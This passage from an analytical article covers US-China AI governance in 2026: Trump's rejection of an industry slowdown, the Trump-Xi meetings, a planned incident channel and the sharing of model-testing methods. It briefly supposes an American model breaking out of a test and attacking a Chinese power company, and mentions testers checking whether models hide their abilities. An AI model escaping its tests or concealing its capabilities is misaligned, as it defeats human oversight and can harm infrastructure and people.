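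China also wants the United Nations to have the main role. On 15 September Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that "no single country or enterprise" could develop effective solutions alone, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Including every UN member in the process would address China's complaint about who writes the rules, but it would probably be far too slow for developers who fear a crisis within a year.

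### Washington also said no

The United States government is not waiting for China to agree, though discussions of Chinese non-signatories can give that impression. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, President Trump rejected the industry's calls for a slowdown. Yeni Safak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reported that he accused "a lot of negative forces" of exaggerating hypothetical risks.

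Trump wrote the next day that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who put him on speaker on stage, and said that nothing Amodei had written would stop American progress. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) describes both episodes and concludes that Trump and Xi had each rejected the idea. Congress did not step in either, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said it would not take the lead on AI safety rules (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*).

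Trump's tone changed somewhat. At an October rally he said the technology could become "too super" and that someone had to keep an eye on it, according to 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI*. But on 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government would oppose anything to "control or stifle" superintelligence, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

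Neither government has accepted what the American companies asked for. Even if DeepSeek and Moonshot had signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July, the American government would still have refused the letter's main request, which was for its support. The two refusals also reinforce each other, because Trump says America must stay ahead of China, and Chinese officials can point to him when they say that American talk of restraint isn't serious.

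### The meetings between Trump and Xi

The two governments have still agreed to talk. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. Trump and Xi met in Washington on 24 September, and afterwards both sides confirmed they would set up a "communication channel" for AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*.

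According to Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI*, Trump said after the discussion that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead, and that he would rather not combine the two countries' efforts. If Xi did propose limits on American AI, the usual view of which country is refusing to slow down would need revising. But Trump gave no details, and he may have mistaken a general appeal for human control for an attempt to slow America down.

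On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected the US and China to use a new dialogue on superintelligence to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in control of the technology, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the leaders' next meeting to advance this dialogue.

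Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails", and Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions. jacquesthibs points out that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. As of early December it was unclear whether officials had begun to compare tests or had only agreed to do so. The two leaders may meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

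A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese publication. The article did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Still, an official who wanted to raise recursive self-improvement in the new dialogue could now cite a party journal instead of an American chief executive.

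### What the channel and the dialogue could do

An incident channel might stop an accident from turning into a conflict. If an American model broke out of a test and attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Washington could tell Beijing that the attack wasn't deliberate. A pacing commitment doesn't offer this protection, since accidents would still happen if AI development slowed.

But the channel only helps if someone uses it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a call on a Pentagon crisis line in 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer takes China's response to COVID-19 as a sign that it would close itself off after a major AI incident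 rather than share what had happened. American companies also have reasons for secrecy, including lawsuits and share prices.

Thorbecke also objects that such a channel works only after something has gone wrong, and wants companies and researchers to exchange information directly. These exchanges could start without a treaty. For example, Chinese and American testers might compare how they check whether a model is hiding its abilities, without revealing how anyone trained it. Antitrust law and fear of espionage would limit what they could share.

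The exchange of testing methods comes closer to what pacing would need. If both governments used the same test for automated AI research, they could at least recognise the same danger when it appeared. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the consultancy DGA, said in September that the two governments had not yet agreed on which models to test, how to test them or what part governments should play. Even if they agreed on all three, each would still be free to continue development after an alarming result.
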